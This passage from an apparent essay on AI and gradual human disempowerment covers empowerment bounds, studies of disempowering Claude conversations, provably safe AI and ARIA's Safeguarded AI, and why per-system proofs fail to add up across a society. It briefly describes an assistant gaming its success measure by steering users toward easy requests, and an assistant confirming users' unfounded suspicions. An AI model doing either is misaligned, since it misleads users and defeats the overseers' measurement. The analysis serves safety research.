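It is a lower bound, in bits, on how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals, and therefore also on people's empowerment. Unlike the lower bound based on attainment power, it allows goals to overlap and doesn't require predicting how people would pursue goals they don't have.

Under the noisy relay, P is 0.85 and q is 0.25, so the floor is 1.15 bits. With a thousand logged days, P is uncertain by about four percentage points, so the auditor could safely claim about 0.99 bits. The auditor also has to check that P is above q, because consistent failure is informative too. Under the hidden shift, a trusting resident never succeeds, yet the floor is still 0.42 bits.

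The theorem assumes that every goal is equally likely, but our resident wants A on 90% of days. In the always-A office, her success rate is therefore 90%, and the formula gives 1.37 bits, although her true empowerment is 0. To correct for this, the auditor has to calculate the success rate for each permit separately and average the four rates, which gives 25%, the same as chance, and a floor of 0. The auditor needs a long log to do this, because the resident wants each of the other permits only about once a month.

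Someone also has to record what people were trying to achieve, because button presses don't reliably show it. A resident who has worked out the hidden shift presses D to get A, and anyone scoring from a log of presses would count this as a failure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the floor as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement makes the measurement unreliable. For instance, an assistant could raise its success rate by steering people towards requests that are easy to fulfil. The success rate also doesn't show what would happen if the assistant changed its rule.

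### Assistants in everyday use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment in real use, looks for harm to users instead of counting successes. It analyses 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

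A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, which is a lenient test with only four levels. The first model also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

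Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, more than any other kind of severe potential. That would be 76,000 conversations a day if there were a hundred million in total. Often the assistant had confirmed a user's unfounded suspicions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The study also found signs of actual harm. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending an AI-written message they regretted. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret something may never tell the assistant.

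In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed, so this doesn't establish that the assistant became more harmful. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, except where they had shown signs of regret, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of retained influence.

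Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring findings in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and classified 72% as led by the human with the AI assisting. The AI did all or nearly all of the work in 18.2%. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of the least important tasks but only 13% of the most important ones.

These figures have weaker support than the size of the sample suggests. For each characteristic they measured, Shao and colleagues compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations and adjusted its instructions until the two agreed on all ten. They don't report accuracy on any other conversations. The data also exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the products in which the AI works most independently, so the study can't show how much people delegate overall.

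Interviews and observation can reveal what transcripts leave out. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked their continued use to gains in their own agency. This is good evidence about why people keep using AI, but weaker evidence that they have more control over their lives, because people rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably.

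None of these studies measures influence as the earlier specifications define it. Sharma and colleagues deliberately define disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by what she can do. Under their definition, a resident who always wants permit A and always gets it would not count as disempowered, even if she could no longer get anything else. Both transcript studies also lack records of the same people over time, which an auditor would need to detect the growing reliance in Oberman's model. An auditor could instead follow volunteers for a year and regularly repeat the test suggested for council members, in which people decide before they see the AI's advice.

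Even that would measure individuals one at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI and little access to data on real use. Small losses of autonomy might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they affect society as a whole. The report calls this possibility highly speculative and notes that researchers lack methods for detecting such combined effects.

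## Do guarantees about single systems add up to a guarantee for a society?

If researchers can't yet detect how small losses of autonomy combine, regulators could try to prevent each loss by requiring every AI system to prove, before each action, that the action would not reduce human control. If no single action reduces control, it seems that no series of actions can either.

### Actions that carry proofs

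*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out the most ambitious version of this idea. Developers would supply "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run the code only after checking the proof. "Provable contracts" would extend this to physical actions, so that a drone or a DNA synthesiser would act only after its hardware had checked the action against the rules. "Provable meta-contracts" would govern how people write and change these contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

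The AI that proposes an action doesn't have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One checker that can handle nearly all of mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable, malicious AI may find out how. This is a good reason to want proofs about computers. But a proof covers only what its model includes, and human control can fail because of something outside the model, even if no malicious AI is looking for a flaw.

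Tegmark and Omohundro later joined Dalrymple and colleagues in a more modest proposal, which accepts bounds on the probability of harm as well as outright proofs. They also suggest monitoring each system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a backup ready to take over. They acknowledge that technical solutions won't be enough unless people implement them globally.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the proposal into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised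 AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised thesis of the programme she now directs, Nora Ammann reports that £18 million meant for that work has gone into tools for modelling and proof instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and the programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity. So the technology has advanced faster than expected, but political agreement has lagged. The original hope depends on both, because an AI system can still reduce human control if nobody requires it to come with proofs.

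### Three hundred small changes

Even if every system had a valid proof, people could still lose most of their influence, depending on the baseline used to measure loss. A rule against any loss would be too strict, since almost every change to a service takes some option away from someone. Suppose the rule instead lets each change remove up to 1% of the influence people had just before it. After 300 changes, each correctly proven to follow the rule, people could have only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of their original influence.

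The table compares this moving baseline with a fixed floor at 80% of the original influence and with a shared budget that divides a total allowed loss of 20% equally among the 300 changes.

| Rule | Most that one change may remove | Result if 300 changes each remove as much as they may |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline | 1% | All pass, and 4.9% of the influence remains |
| Fixed floor | 1%, if at least 80% of the original remains | 22 pass, and 80.2% remains |
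| Shared budget | 0.074% | All pass, and 80% remains |

The floor admits changes first come, first served. The first 22 changes use up nearly all the loss it allows, so the verifier rejects the 23rd even if it would be the most useful. The floor can fail when several changes happen at once. Suppose influence stands at 81% and ten offices each check a change that would remove 1% of it. Each change alone would leave 80.2%, so all ten pass, but together they leave 73.3%.

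A budget prevents this, because each office has to draw its allowance before it acts. Losses are easiest to track on a logarithmic scale, where they add up instead of multiplying. A 1% loss uses 0.0145 bits of the total budget of 0.322 bits. But the equal division works only if someone knows in advance how many changes there will be. Releasing half of the remaining budget each year would keep it from running out, but would leave very little for later changes.

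Since a total doesn't show who bears the loss, a budget would also need to be combined with a floor for each person.

Any floor may become impossible to maintain, as Heitzig and Potham warn about a floor on their own measure of long-term power. Suppose influence stands at 81%, and the last clerks who can run direct service are about to retire. Whatever the assistant does, their retirement will remove 2% of that influence, leaving about 79%, which is below the floor. The specification needs a fallback for these cases, such as choosing the action with the smallest loss and alerting the public. Such a fallback is sensible, but it means the specification no longer guarantees the floor.

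Budgets also depend on two changes together doing no more damage than the sum of their separate losses, which is often not the case. Suppose residents can apply for permits by phone or at a counter, and both work equally well for them. Closing either one removes no influence while the other stays open. If one department closes the phone line and another closes the counter, each could prove a loss of zero, but together they would leave residents with no way to apply.

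### A thousand permit offices

Engineers often combine proofs about components through assume–guarantee reasoning. They prove that each component will behave as required if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Together, these proofs give a guarantee about the whole system only if someone also shows that the assumptions hold when all the components run together.

Suppose a thousand permit offices rely on one team of clerks for direct service. The offices that use the team pay for it, and it closes if fewer than 200 offices use it. An office that installs an AI assistant stops using the clerks. Before installing it, the office proves that pressing the stop control will remove the assistant and restore direct service, assuming the clerks are still there.

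The team stays open while the first 800 offices install assistants. When the 801st installs one, only 199 users are left and the team closes. The stop control can no longer restore direct service in any of the 801 offices, although nothing has changed inside the first 800. Each conditional proof is still valid, but the assumption they share is now false. To get direct service back, 200 offices would have to return together, and someone would have to rehire the clerks.

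Dalrymple and colleagues could fairly reply that these proofs don't meet their standard, which requires a world model to include every potential future effect that matters to the specification. Each office's model leaves out the office's effect on the clerks. They also describe the work in the opposite order, starting with the property of the whole system and deriving what has to be proved about each component. But they acknowledge that some components have no formal specification, such as the software that recognises objects in a self-driving car. In a country, almost everything lacks one, including the clerks' willingness to stay in their jobs.

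The missing condition is easy to state in this example: at least 200 offices must always use the clerks. This is an inductive invariant if an office may stop using them only while more than 200 still do, because the condition holds at the start, when all thousand offices use the clerks, and every step then preserves it.

No office can enforce this condition alone. Someone has to keep a central register and have the power to refuse the 801st office. They also have to process departures one at a time, because otherwise two offices could leave at once when 201 remain. A meta-contract of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose could do this by issuing 800 digital tokens and preventing any assistant from starting without one. Alternatively, a legislature could pay for the clerks no matter how few offices used them, but the guarantee would then depend on future budgets.

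Even 200 users may not be enough if many offices need to stop their assistants at the same time. Eight hundred copies of one assistant could develop the same fault on the same day, and a team that can serve only 200 offices couldn't take on another 800. The clerks would need spare capacity for the largest number of offices that might return at once, and paying for it could use up much of the money the assistants save.

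Power engineers face a similar problem. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project within ARIA's £59 million programme to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. Central control of so many devices would be too complex, so AI agents would make local decisions. Grid operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. A car charger that is safe by itself can help overload the grid if a million others switch on at the same moment. But every device can measure the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply, and reduce its use in response. The permit offices have no comparable signal that the clerks are about to close.

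Whoever enforces the condition also gains power. The body that issues the tokens could favour some offices or quietly raise the limit, so people's control over that body needs a specification too. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this danger, observing that companies have become increasingly successful at capturing their regulators, and that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government. They hope that contracts could solve such problems by making all participants bear the costs they impose on others. In this example, each departing office could replace the fees that the clerks lose, but whoever wrote the contract would first have to realise that the other offices depended on the clerks.

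### What is harder about a society

Ammann, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, treats this as an open question for her programme. She asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions broadly aligned with human interests. A proof would need a model of how those channels work, and people disagree about that.

Suppose a ministry's model predicts that automating a benefits office will not reduce claimants' influence, while a claimants' group predicts a 5% loss. If automation must preserve influence in every proposed model, whoever writes the most pessimistic one can veto it. If the verifier averages the models, the result depends on who chooses the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann's programme includes research on how people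 with different preferences could bargain over specifications. Deliberation and bargaining would make the choice more legitimate, but they can't settle which model is right.

People also adapt to the systems around them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has completed a million miles of testing. It may become less safe if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

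Predictions can change behaviour too. Suppose 400 offices still use the clerks. If an official model predicts that the team will close, 201 of them may leave early to avoid being stranded, and the team will close. If it predicts that the team will survive, they may stay and keep it open. Either forecast would come true once published, so a verifier couldn't choose between them by accuracy. Heitzig and Potham accept that an AI that bases decisions on a world model will sometimes have to make such predictions. They suggest that asking the model counterfactual questions might help.

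Institutions may adapt to the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A ministry that had to show that officials overrode 5% of AI recommendations could have them override trivial ones. It could meet a threshold for human participation, of the kind RAND recommends, by appointing people who always agree with the AI. If changes that removed no more than 0.1% of people's influence needed no proof, a company could divide a large change into small ones, and 223 small changes would together remove 20%.

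Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing the measure higher. This favours requiring a minimum level of influence over rewarding higher scores. But an institution just below the minimum would still gain from manipulating the measurement if that were easier than giving people more influence. Auditors could make manipulation harder by inspecting offices at random. The specification should still be public so that outsiders can examine and challenge it, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider one of the main benefits of their approach.

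Finally, someone has to decide who counts as "the humans". A specification could cover a country's citizens, its residents, or everyone its AI systems affect, including people abroad. This choice can change the result. If a government stops counting the least powerful tenth of residents, the average influence of those still counted goes up, although none of them has gained any. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate measure would also rise, because every person counted lowers it. The institution being assessed should therefore not control who is counted.

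### Would people let it happen?

Some critics doubt that anyone could prove even a single advanced AI system safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspects that provably safe general AI isn't feasible and says a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This is a good reply to Goertzel, but it wouldn't help the thousand offices, whose proofs fail even if current physics is correct.

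*On Controllability of AI* also makes the broader claim that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in unpredictable environments. The claim is much more convincing for a society than for a system whose surroundings are controlled by its designers, where it is too strong because a proof about a power switch can hold however the AI behaves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) questions the threat instead. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and treat the public as largely passive. But disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently fought for rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička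 also expects countries to follow different paths because their institutions differ, and suggests that the European Union's labour and welfare protections may help it cope with the disruption.

This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need will shrink. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Resistance may also start too late, for example if residents protested only after the clerks had gone.

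His critique still matters for specification, because a model of society that leaves out strikes, protests and political conflict will misrepresent what people can do. A specification should also protect people's ability to organise, because they may need it to stop a decline that no verifier foresaw.

### Where local guarantees do add up

Local guarantees combine well when each holds regardless of what the other systems do. Suppose a bank's software prevents each of a thousand AI agents from spending more than £10,000 a day. Together they can't spend more than £10 million a day, even if they cooperate. This limits their spending rather than their influence, since £10 million might be enough to dominate a small market.

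One agent might be allowed to read medical records but not to send messages outside the hospital, while another is allowed to send such messages but not to read the records. If the first can pass information to the second, together they can leak the records without either breaking its own access rules. A specification of access rights therefore has to cover what passes between agents as well as what each agent may do.

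Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with similarly narrow problems, such as ensuring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They point out that this requirement is easy to specify, although researchers keep finding flaws in basic security software. Verification has had some success in security. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people.

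AI may make such work much cheaper. According to *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica report, DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to verify parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. They found no new flaws in those parts and correctly identified known flaws in older versions. The project didn't cover the whole app, and DeepMind says scaling the method to all software will take more work. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a formally verified firewall, which could protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

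Voting systems are another promising case because their rules are already written down. A proof could show that the published result matches the recorded votes and that the system accepted at most one vote from each registered person, but not that AI hadn't manipulated the voters.

A meta-contract could also reject any change to the voting rules that would make it impossible for every all-human coalition to remove AI systems from government. This rule would provide a guarantee about a whole political system without needing a model of the economy or of how people think. But its designers would have to decide whether a future majority could ever repeal it.
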